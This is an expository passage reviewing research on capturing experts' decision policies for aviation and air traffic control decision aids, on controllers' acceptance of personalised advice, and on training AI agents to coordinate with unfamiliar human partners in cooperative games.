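Departures of this kind happen when the expert knows something that the cues omit. For *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) interviewed four experienced emergency call handlers at West Midlands Police. One had immediately graded a call as a top-priority emergency because of the shouting on the line. A model fitted only to the entries on the call handler's form would have no cue for shouting, so it would treat that decision as noise. Similarly, a controller might leave extra room for a pilot who sounds unsure.

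Bootstrapping fits a model to an expert's judgements, so it also preserves the expert's consistent mistakes. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use a framework called the lens model, in which the fitted model's accuracy is the product of two numbers. One is how well the best linear combination of the cues would predict the outcome, and the other is how closely the expert's weighting matches that combination. If these were 0.8 and 0.75, the accuracy would be 0.6. An analyst with good outcome data could aim for 0.8 by fitting a model to the outcomes directly. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, accordingly recommends bootstrapping when such data are missing or poor.

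Armstrong's review found that bootstrapped forecasts were more accurate than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis of 35 studies also found that the models did better overall, but the results varied a good deal. The last column below gives the model's correlation with the outcome minus the judge's, so a negative figure means the judge did better.

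| Judges | What they judged | Cases | Model minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 psychology graduate students | Students' first-year grades | 110 | +0.17 |
| A graduate admissions committee (Dawes) | Later ratings by faculty | 111 | +0.06 |
| 43 bank loan officers (Goldberg) | Which companies went bankrupt | 60 | +0.03 |
| 40 general practitioners | Whether to prescribe an antidepressant | 20 | −0.05 |
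| 10 clinical experts | IQ scores from inkblot tests | 30 | −0.14 and −0.17 |

The gains in the two famous cases are smaller than the 0.12 in the worked example. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. However, they excluded studies in which judges received feedback, reasoning that people rarely get it in real life. An air traffic controller sees within minutes how a turn worked out, so her departures from a simple policy may reflect more knowledge than those of an admissions committee.

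In a recent, larger test, Hardy and colleagues asked 1,440 people in the US, recruited online, to estimate average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world, and trained models on the estimates. The models improved accuracy, most of all for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed and participants probably knew least. Each person judged only one city in each of three groups, so the improvement probably came from averaging many people's estimates as well as from removing each person's inconsistency.

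Control rooms often lack the outcome data needed to repeat such a test. Collisions, for example, are too rare to correlate with a controller's judgements. Armstrong's advice favours bootstrapping when outcome data are lacking, but that is also when it is hardest to find out whether the model or the expert is better. Most studies of operators therefore measure how often the model agrees with them.

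### Cognitive Shadow

The defence and aerospace company Thales has built policy capturing into a decision aid called Cognitive Shadow. Most research on the aid comes from Thales or university groups working with the company, so the favourable results still need independent replication.

The software records each decision and the features of the situation. It trains seven kinds of model on these records, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. It can combine their predictions or use whichever model best predicts decisions held back from training. The software updates the models as the operator makes more decisions.

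Cognitive Shadow can give advice in two ways. In warning mode, which its developers also call shadowing, the operator decides first and the software warns the operator only if the decision differs from the model's prediction. In recommendation mode, the software proposes a decision before the operator decides. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) compared the two modes on a simulated task of judging the threat from aircraft. In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for warning mode, which they prefer because it keeps the pilot in charge. They are concerned about automation bias, the habit of following a machine's suggestion instead of thinking the problem through.

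Warning mode has another advantage for a system that keeps learning, because it obtains the operator's own decision before giving any advice. If the software learned from decisions that operators had changed on its advice, it would partly be copying itself, and its agreement with the operator would rise even if the decisions did not improve.

### Pilots deciding whether to land

Thales's main aviation example is the go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. Pilots are supposed to consider one when an approach is unstable, with the aircraft well off its proper path or speed. *Pilots' decision-making during unstabilized approaches* (Salvan, Marois and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around.

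In *Policy Capturing to Support Pilot Decision-Making*, Marois, Lafond and colleagues (2023) modelled how three pilots decided whether to land after reading lists of facts about an approach. According to Salvan and colleagues, the models of individual pilots had an error rate of about 12%, but made no errors when the researchers combined all three by majority vote.

Salvan and colleagues extended this to four pilots with an average of 18.8 years' experience. Each case had 21 features, such as wind, speed and distance from the correct path, some of them shown on a drawing of a cockpit display. The pilots could skip any case they thought unrealistic. Each judged 50, and the software trained one group model on all 200 decisions. The most accurate of the seven methods was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common decision among the most similar past cases.

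All four pilots then judged the same 30 new cases. The researchers counted the majority's choice as correct, and the group model matched it in 29 cases, an error rate of 3.3%. But the majority chose to land in 27 of the 30, so a rule that always predicted landing would have been wrong only 10% of the time. The model did better than that rule only because it predicted two of the three go-arounds.

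The pilots also received a warning when they disagreed with the model. Their median agreement with the majority rose from 86.7% to 90%. Salvan and colleagues report this rise as statistically significant, but an exact test on four pilots cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, because all four would improve by chance one time in 16. A more basic problem is that the advice came from a model of the group and the score measured agreement with the group, so pilots who followed the advice would tend to score higher whether or not their decisions became safer.

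A model of what most pilots do could make landings more dangerous. The researchers tried to balance the cases between landings and go-arounds using a rule from interviews with expert pilots, but the pilots chose to land far more often than the rule implied. If pilots as a group are too willing to land, the model will learn to favour landing too. It will then warn the one pilot who wants to go around, even though an unnecessary go-around usually wastes some time and fuel while a wrong landing can kill people. Salvan and colleagues recognise the bias and plan to train on balanced data. That would give the software more go-arounds to learn from, but it would not correct cases in which the pilots should have gone around and did not.

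Ramon Alaman and colleagues moved the task to a flight simulator. Four pilots flew unstable approaches for three hours each. They were probably the same pilots as before, since their average experience was also 18.8 years. The experimenter paused the simulation at 1,000 feet and asked for a decision. If the pilot continued, the experimenter asked again at 500 feet. This produced 63 usable decisions. The seven models' accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 99.8%.

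The highest figure is probably much too optimistic. The researchers had no separate test set and tuned and scored the models on the same decisions, which they acknowledge could lead to overfitting. The test left out one decision at a time, so when a pilot had decided twice on one approach, the model could train on one decision and predict the other. Schneider had avoided this problem with drone operators by holding back whole missions. The pilots were also told to fly approaches that would lead to a particular result, so the aircraft's state may have revealed the decision. The study does show that the software can collect decisions from a running simulator, which was its main purpose.

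### Asking for the cases that matter

Experts have little time to judge cases, so developers want each case to be as informative as possible. Cases near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the expert's choice, should be the most useful. Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, asked people to create such cases themselves.

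The participants were 44 students and employees of a Canadian university, not pilots. In each case they chose how an aircraft should deal with bad weather: stay on track, fly round it on either of two routes, or fly over it. They decided for themselves how to weigh fuel against distance from the storm. After 130 ordinary cases they judged 20 more, and for each of these they also picked their second-best option and changed one feature of the case until they preferred that option. For example, someone who preferred flying round a storm to flying over it might lower the storm's top.

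For half the participants, the software trained on all 150 ordinary choices. For the rest, the 20 altered cases replaced the last 20 ordinary ones. In a final set of 20 new cases, the first group's models predicted 71.8% of initial choices and the second group's predicted 58.9%. When the researchers later built both kinds of model for every participant, the figures were 67.5% and 63.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chance differences between the groups therefore probably explain part of the original gap.

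Sampling near the boundary may still be a sound idea. Participants who made smaller changes tended to benefit more from their altered cases, and they rejected the software's advice less often. But most participants made large changes. If a participant lowers the storm from 38,000 feet to 15,000, the altered case shows only that the boundary is somewhere in between. Ramon Alaman and colleagues now plan to have the software generate the altered cases and ask users to check them.

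The study also recorded how people responded to advice based on their own past choices. In the group with ordinary training cases, agreement with the model rose from 71.8% to 85.9% after advice, so participants changed their decision in about half of the cases where they had disagreed with the model. In the rest they kept their decision, much as air traffic controllers in simulator experiments have sometimes rejected their own past solutions. Because each participant set their own priorities, the task had no correct answers for judging whether it was wiser to change a decision or keep it.

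### Predicting when the model will be wrong

An operator who receives a warning needs to know whether to believe it. Thales has added a second model, a meta-model, to Cognitive Shadow to predict when the first model will be wrong. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) explains that the meta-model looks for patterns in the first model's errors and uses the features of each new situation to estimate how reliable the first model will be.

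Suppose a model of a pilot's landing decisions is right 95% of the time in light winds and 60% of the time in strong crosswinds. If a fifth of approaches have strong crosswinds, its overall accuracy is 88%, which is too low for light winds and too high for strong crosswinds. A meta-model could show the pilot which condition applies, but it has to be trained on the first model's errors, and an accurate model makes few. The group model in the go-around study made one error in 30 test cases, which is too few to reveal a pattern. An error also means only that the model's output differed from the expert's decision, so the meta-model can't identify cases in which both are mistaken.

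The evidence on whether such estimates help is limited. Ramon Alaman and Marois's group cite one study in which displaying a system's confidence improved expert pilots' decisions, and another in which it made no difference to novices. Schulze and colleagues plan to test Cognitive Shadow's recommendations and confidence estimates, but have so far reported only how people perform without them. Their 35 participants, mostly students, classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting suspicious features. Average accuracy was about 81% after the researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores.

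Participants mostly erred by choosing the less threatening category. In the three main scenarios, they recognised 96–97% of friendly vessels but only 60–75% of suspect ones. Policy capturing would remove the random part of these errors but keep the tendency to underestimate threats. Because every vessel has a known correct answer, the planned experiments can measure whether advice makes decisions more accurate, which the go-around studies could not.

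### Giving an expert's policy to several drones

An agent can also act on a captured policy instead of using it to advise the expert. For example, a developer could capture how a few experts sort vessels into friendly, uncertain and suspect, and give the resulting policy to three drones that patrol together.

In a simulation, the developer could measure how well the policy reproduces the experts' classifications and test whether the drones can use it to coordinate. It would be much harder to learn from the simulation how the policy handles real sensors, which miss objects and produce conflicting reports, or whether the experts would have been right about real threats.

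Sharing one policy makes the drones predictable to each other and to an operator who knows how the experts think, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three drones misclassifies 10% of vessels and they decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they use the same policy and receive the same information, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and their agreement gives the operator no additional reason to trust them. Different viewing angles would make some of the errors independent, but not those that come from a mistaken belief the experts shared.

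## Simulator experiments with professional air traffic controllers

In the weather study, people sometimes rejected advice based on their own past choices. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn had already run a stricter test with professional air traffic controllers. They wanted to find out whether controllers would accept a machine that did what they would do, so they showed each controller his or her own earlier solutions to the same conflicts, disguised as the machine's advice.

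A decision aid that always proposed a controller's own solution would have perfect strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) requires only that the aid's behaviour look like the controller's, so the aid doesn't have to reason like a controller. Earlier projects had tried to build automation that solved conflicts as people do, but they could not guarantee that its solutions matched any particular person's.

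### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early account of the experiment, which was part of a European project called MUFASA. The experiment used no conflict-solving algorithm. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first worked through short traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers made four different-looking versions of each of four traffic patterns by rotating the pattern and renaming its waypoints.

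The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. When the controllers came back, a supposed automatic aid proposed a change of heading or speed for each planned conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the advisories came from the controller's own solution to that conflict, and the rest from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. In the debriefing, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

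The controllers accepted 75.0% of the advisories based on their own solutions and 56.6% of those based on a colleague's. They also responded faster to advisories based on their own solutions, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Both differences were statistically significant.

The amount of traffic had almost as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they may not have had time to evaluate the advice fully when traffic was heavy. If so, a high acceptance rate does not always mean that controllers agreed with the advice.

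The most surprising result was that controllers rejected a quarter (64 of 256) of the advisories that were based on their own solutions. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8%), but 64 fits the total number of acceptances in the thesis.

Some of these advisories may not have matched the controller very well. A solution from the first session could have been one she regretted or had since improved on. Westin, Borst and Hilburn also explain in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some advisories were exact copies of a controller's solution, while others were averages of what the controller had done over several repetitions.

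### Why controllers disagree with themselves

The follow-up tested three explanations for the rejections. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from day to day, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have shown them why the advice made sense. Fourteen Swedish volunteers took part, nine of them trainees about to start on-the-job training and five experienced controllers.

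To test consistency, the researchers had each participant solve the same conflict four times, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. Two aircraft at the same speed and altitude approached each other at right angles, much like the two airliners in the earlier example. The conflict was symmetrical so that neither aircraft was the obvious one to turn.

Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, counted people as consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of the four repetitions. Only three consistently chose the same aircraft, type of command and direction of turn. Many more were consistent when judged only on whether they steered the first aircraft they handled behind the other one or in front of it. Seven usually steered it behind and four usually steered it in front.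 The three who did each equally often were all trainees.

Eleven of the 14 participants made the same choice at least three times out of four, but about nine would be expected to do so if they had each tossed a coin every time, since the probability is 62.5%. Stronger evidence of consistency is that six participants made the same choice all four times, when chance alone would produce about two.

The controllers agreed more on the result than on how to reach it. Seven of them usually had the same aircraft pass behind the other, but some turned one aircraft to do this and some turned the other. An advisory could therefore match a controller's usual traffic pattern but turn the aircraft she would have left alone, and it is hard to know whether she would mind.

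Some controllers were also more consistent in their timing than others. Eight acted within the same 15-second window in every repetition, while the others' actions were spread over 22 to 35 seconds. The simulator may have made the controllers' timing look more regular than it is, because it gave a first alert 44 seconds into the scenario and a more urgent one at 74 seconds, and about nine in ten first actions came between the two.

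Participants' stated preferences differed from what they did in the simulator. When Westin and colleagues showed them the conflict afterwards, none said they would turn the second aircraft behind the first, but 34% of the recorded solutions were right turns that did this.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no differences in acceptance to analyse. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, even though the two sources gave identical advice. Two controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

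The nine trainees compared the original display with one that showed the positions of other aircraft more fully. They found the fuller display easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference far too small to confirm the MUFASA result.

Inconsistency is therefore the most plausible explanation for the rejections, as Westin and colleagues also suggest. However, this conclusion rests partly on the lack of support for the other two explanations, and the tests of those were too small to rule them out.

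### Training a model for each person

MUFASA had replayed recordings, but a working aid would need a model that could handle unrecorded conflicts. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) showed that a program could learn a strategy from an operator's demonstrations and apply it to similar conflicts. In *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2020), Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues tried this in more realistic traffic with 12 university staff and students, none of them professional controllers.

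Each participant controlled traffic for four 20-minute runs. Whenever they gave a command, the simulator saved it with a solution space diagram, which shows the speeds and headings open to one aircraft and blocks out those that would bring it too close to another. MUFASA's controllers had used a version of the same diagram. For each participant, the researchers trained three neural networks on the first three runs to predict the type, direction and size of a command from the diagram, then tested them on the fourth.

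To avoid rewarding a model that always predicted a person's favourite command, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of simple accuracy:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For a model that predicts right or left turns, TP and TN are the numbers of right and left turns it predicts correctly, FP is the number of left turns it predicts as right, and FN is the number of right turns it predicts as left. Suppose a person makes 80 right turns and 20 left turns, and the model correctly predicts 72 of the right turns and 12 of the left. Its accuracy is 84%, hardly better than the 80% it would get by always predicting "right". Its MCC is (72 × 12 − 8 × 8) / 1,600 = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

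The personal models averaged 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type of command. Overall, they scored 0.08 higher than general models trained on a mixture of everyone's data, a statistically significant difference. One participant's models gained 0.20, but two participants' models did worse than the general ones.

More consistent participants were easier to model, with a correlation of 0.75 between their consistency and the models' scores. If someone shown the same picture turns right seven times out of ten, no model that sees only the picture can be correct more than 70% of the time on average. Inconsistent training examples also make it harder for a model to learn the person's usual choice.

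van Rooijen and colleagues measured consistency in a rather crude way, however. For the type and direction of commands, it was the share taken by the most common choice. Someone who always turned left in one kind of conflict and right in another would score as inconsistent, despite following a perfectly regular rule. What looks like erratic behaviour can also be planning. Some participants deliberately steered an aircraft towards a distant one for a while to get it past a nearby one. The picture showed only the present moment, so the networks had no way of recognising a plan with several steps.

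The test was fairly easy because there were only two traffic scenarios, and the fourth run repeated one the participant had already completed. The simulator also saved pictures only when someone gave a command. The pictures therefore left out the moments when a participant decided to wait, so the networks could not learn when to act.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, a larger European project that reported its results in 2022, tested learned models with professional controllers. Before its trials, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) predicted in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own solutions or if the display explained it better.

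*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results for 32 of the 34 controllers recruited, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. They had much more experience than the MUFASA group, averaging 21.3 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six scenarios repeated six times in rotated versions. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and proposed a heading change for each conflict. They could accept the proposal, adjust it or replace it with an altitude change. Only the Swedish controllers could also reject it and deal with the other aircraft instead. The main experiment used two of the six scenarios, with aircraft converging at 68 degrees in one and 134 in the other.

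The advice came from three sources. A personal model represented the individual controller's preferences. A group model, a neural network trained on solution space diagrams, represented the controllers as a whole. The optimised model ignored controllers' preferences and used a standard algorithm in which aircraft repel each other like electric charges and are attracted to their destination. A learning program adjusted how far ahead the algorithm looked and its target separation to keep aircraft apart with as little extra flying as possible.

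The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each controller too, but there was too little data for the networks to learn reliably. Instead, they built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. These patterns were often faint because, although a few controllers were highly consistent, most varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The group model had 720 examples to learn from in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, where the researchers combined the data from both countries.

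The table shows which advice controllers agreed with most and least, with all levels of explanation taken together.

| Site and angle between aircraft | Separation the optimised model aimed for | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant difference | No significant difference |
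| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers preferred the optimised advice, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They usually accepted it as given, but tended to adjust the personal and group advice slightly. Their final separation differed from the advised one by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with the optimised model and 1.62 with the personal model. They even rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice from their personal model, which suggests that the personal models had captured little of how they worked.

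In the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, controllers liked the optimised advice least and changed its separation significantly more than they changed that of the personal or group advice. In the 68-degree conflict, they rated personal and optimised advice about equally and responded significantly faster to personal advice than to group advice.

Controllers in the two countries may not have different tastes in automation, because the optimised model gave them very different advice. In Italy it acted 20 seconds into the scenario, with a turn of about 15 degrees and a fairly tight margin. In Sweden, where the researchers gave the learning program other settings to choose from, it acted after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal models. It also aimed for a margin of 10.5 miles, more than twice the usual 5-mile minimum. Whether that counts as optimised is debatable, since the stated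 aim was to keep detours short. "Optimised" meant the best of the options the researchers had allowed, so the experiment cannot show whether controllers generally prefer optimised or personal advice.

### When an explanation makes advice less welcome

Each controller saw the advice with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading, the middle added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a sentence giving the intended separation. Explanation had no significant overall effect, though Westin and colleagues note a slight tendency for responses to get worse with more of it. The effect also depended on the type of advice. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, more explanation raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it for the personal and optimised advice.

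The researchers suggest that the explanation showed controllers how much separation the agent was aiming for, which made it easier for them to notice when they would have chosen something else. To examine this, the researchers divided the controllers at each site into two groups, according to whether their usual separation was close to the optimised model's target or further from it. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the full explanation, the median controller in the closer group left the advised separation unchanged, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

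This analysis is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers chose the groups after noticing a pattern in the data. With seven measures, three levels of explanation, two conflicts and two sites, there were 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, and in ten of these the controllers with the closer preferences responded more favourably. That is more than chance would usually produce, and it makes sense that controllers care about separation. But a new experiment that varied the advised separation would be much more convincing.

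If the interpretation is right, acceptance can drop even when the explanation works. For example, a controller who wants 7 miles because the weather is rough has good reason to change the advice after learning that the agent is aiming for 6.

### What the project recommended

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) turned the project's results into guidelines for designers, but the data support personalisation less clearly than the guidelines do. According to one guideline, controllers are more likely to accept and agree with a system that adapts to their preferences. The Swedish results partly support this, but the results for the 68-degree conflict in Italy contradict it. According to another, basing advice on the group's preferences brings no added benefit, but in the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, controllers agreed with the group advice significantly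 more than with the optimised advice.

The guidelines also conclude that the greatest benefits came from highly personalised advice with little explanation. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because explanation had no main effect and the effects of personalisation were inconsistent.

Cocchioni and colleagues' other recommendations fit the evidence better. They call for much more data from each individual and identify separation as a suitable preference for an aid to adapt to. In their view, a system should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any departure from them. They advise against systems that merely mimic the controller, which they warn could make air traffic control less efficient, and want developers to check personalised advice against separate performance targets.

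### Acceptance, safety and efficiency

MUFASA and MAHALO measured how controllers responded to advice. Neither tested whether the final solutions were safer or shorter than those the controllers would have found alone, and controllers may like an aid that does not improve their solutions.

Take the controller with the two converging airliners, whose own plan leaves 7 miles and adds 2.5 nautical miles to the flight. If an aid proposes that same plan, the flight is 2.5 miles longer whether she accepts the advice or rejects it and does the same thing by hand. Now suppose that another aid proposes the 6-mile plan, which adds 1.3 miles, and that she accepts it 57% of the time, as controllers did with their colleagues' solutions in MUFASA. If she uses her own plan the rest of the time, the average extra distance is

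0.57 × 1.3 + 0.43 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8

The less popular aid saves about 0.7 miles per encounter, while the perfect copy saves none. This comparison leaves out some drawbacks of the less popular aid. The 6-mile plan is more likely to need a second instruction, and rejecting advice takes time and attention. A controller who has to reject nearly half the advice may stop using the aid. A copy could also save her some work even if it saves no fuel.

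Safety is harder to judge from these experiments. In MUFASA, the researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, so nobody had to catch a dangerous one. Westin warns that a conformal system can gain people's trust regardless of how well it performs. A controller may look less carefully at a proposal that fits her habits, even when it repeats one of her regular mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting a few faulty advisories, some in the controller's style and some not, and counting how many of each she catches.

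Personalisation could also complicate shift handovers. The controller taking over has to understand what her colleague was doing and why, which is harder if their aids behave differently.

Westin and colleagues suggest using conformance mainly to introduce a new aid. The aid would first propose what the controller would do anyway, then move gradually towards better solutions as she came to trust it. This seems sensible, but that trust might also make her less likely to question its later advice. The follow-up did not test the idea.

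Westin, Borst and Hilburn took part in all the experiments with professionals described here, so replication by other teams would strengthen the evidence. Work published in 2026 has taken other directions. *Solution space path planning* presents a method that computes routes by working out where conflicts would occur, and describes learning-based methods as still far from ready for controllers to use in operations. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* had professionals assess how well agents controlled traffic, rather than whether controllers would accept the agents' advice.

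Nunes and colleagues and the MAHALO results paper both discuss a compromise that combines personal and optimised advice. The controller could set the separation she wants, and an optimiser would find the shortest route that provides it. For the two airliners, an immediate turn of about 7 degrees would give her the full 7 miles of separation and add about 1.2 miles to the flight, half as much as her own plan. She might still object to turning an aircraft ten minutes before the crossing when she prefers to wait until five. An aid could learn that preference too, if her timing is more consistent than that of many of the Swedish participants.

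## Experiments with AI agents trained for unfamiliar human partners

The controllers in MUFASA and MAHALO could change or override any advice they disliked. An agent that works some of the controls itself has to coordinate with its partner from moment to moment, and that partner is often someone it never trained with. Working with such a partner without practising together first is called zero-shot coordination. Researchers study it mainly in cooperative games, because agents can play them millions of times in training and people can play them online.

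### Why practising with copies fails

The easiest way to give an agent a practice partner is to use a copy of the agent. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human Go players. In cooperative tasks, however, it tends to produce agents that work well only with copies of themselves.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on. A person turns one and an agent turns the other, at the same moment and without speaking. If both turn to their own right, or both to their own left, the aircraft pass safely and the team scores 1. Otherwise, they stay in conflict and the team scores 0.

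| | Agent turns right | Agent turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Person turns right | 1 | 0 |
| Person turns left | 0 | 1 |

Two copies that start by choosing at random will soon settle on whichever side happens to work first. The score favours neither side, so about half of all training runs should end with agents that always turn left. Such an agent scores 1 every time with its copy and 0 with a person who always turns right, because it has learned a private convention, a habit that works only with partners who share it.

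Cross-play tests an agent with partners that were trained separately from it, and can reveal this problem without human participants. Agents from different training runs choose the same side half the time, so they average 0.5 together, while each scores 1 with a copy of itself.

A best response is the policy with the highest expected score against a given partner or group of partners. Suppose an agent scores one point each time it turns the same way as its partner. If the partner turns right 90% of the time, the best response is to turn right, which scores 0.9 on average. If half of all partners always turn right and half always turn left, no fixed choice averages more than 0.5. But if the same pair meets ten times, the agent can guess once and then copy the direction its partner chose, for an average of 9.5 out of 10. An agent for unfamiliar people therefore needs to practise with suitable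 partners and adjust to the partner it gets.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why private conventions do less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In their competitive example, an agent expects to score 3 against a perfect opponent, but scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses an option worth 8 if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team scores 1, the worst possible result.

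### Practising with a clone of human players

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen try to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The five kitchen layouts create different problems. In one, the cooks move around a narrow ring and can easily block each other. In another, a counter separates them and neither can make soup alone.

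The researchers recorded 12 to 17 two-person games in each layout. They divided the recordings in half and trained a separate clone on each half. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other was kept for testing, as a human proxy the agent had not trained with. The agent trained with copies of itself at first and then increasingly with the first clone. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other repeatedly, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

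When paired with the proxy, self-play agents struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better, and the one that had practised with the test proxy itself did better still. The gap between these last two shows how much performance can drop when an agent trains with one clone and is tested with another, even if both clones imitate similar players.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or in a population of similar agents. It did best in three layouts and about as well as the best of the other agents in the remaining two, where the clones were poor models of human play.

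Its advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the more rigid agents, which the proxy could not do. In the ring, for example, self-play agents usually went in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Tests with a proxy that never adapts will therefore overstate the harm done by a rigid agent.

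The clone behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so the agent met a wider range of situations in training. This variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, may explain why the clone helped. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Practising with many simulated partners

Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with varied artificial partners could by itself do much to prepare an agent to work with people. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, begins with 32 separate self-play runs that differ only in their random starting values. Each run may settle on a different convention. The researchers save each agent before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners with different habits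 and levels of skill. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole group. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with the unskilled partners greatly improved the agents' performance. Paired with a human proxy, agents trained with the full group averaged 10.6 soups per game, while those trained only with the finished partners averaged 4.7. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

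In the test with people, 114 online participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human clone. The clones in this study were based on only five recorded games per layout, split between training and testing, so better clones might have narrowed the gap. However, Strouse and colleagues say their clones gave results comparable to Carroll's.

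Participants also said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative, in line with the scores. But they also preferred the clone-trained agent to one trained in a population of agents learning together, although teams delivered similar numbers of soups with either agent. Some players remarked that certain partners moved around them while others got stuck until the player stepped aside, a difference that the number of deliveries alone would not have revealed.

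### Good scores without much teamwork

A team can also score well because the agent does most of the work itself. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, built a simulated kitchen where mixed-ingredient soups earned more points but required the cooks to pass ingredients across a counter. A pair of simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408, while a pair that worked separately scored 306. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored about the same as the pair that worked separately, and people who played with these agents could not score much higher.

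Paleja and colleagues think the agent may learn to do the whole job without help because about a third of its training partners are unskilled and act at random. If so, the partners that make the agent robust also teach it not to rely on anyone, and a developer who wants teamwork would need to choose the mix of skilled and unskilled partners carefully.

They also tried one of Carroll's published agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. When the person began passing onions over the counter, which saves walking, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game and the team scored 0. When the person adapted to the agent and carried ingredients round the ring as it did, the team scored 40. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, but it shows that an agent can fail completely when its training leaves out a sensible human plan.

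In Paleja's experiment with 50 people, some participants could read the agent's policy as a decision tree and edit it between games. Their teams improved more than teams that could only read the tree. However, agents with policies that people could not read scored higher overall, and every approach scored below a simple collaborative program.

People may also want something that the score does not reward. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions to the tomato soup, which makes it worthless. All the agent's training partners tried to maximise the same score, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences. The paper's remedy is to train agents with partners that have various preferences, even ones that lower the score.

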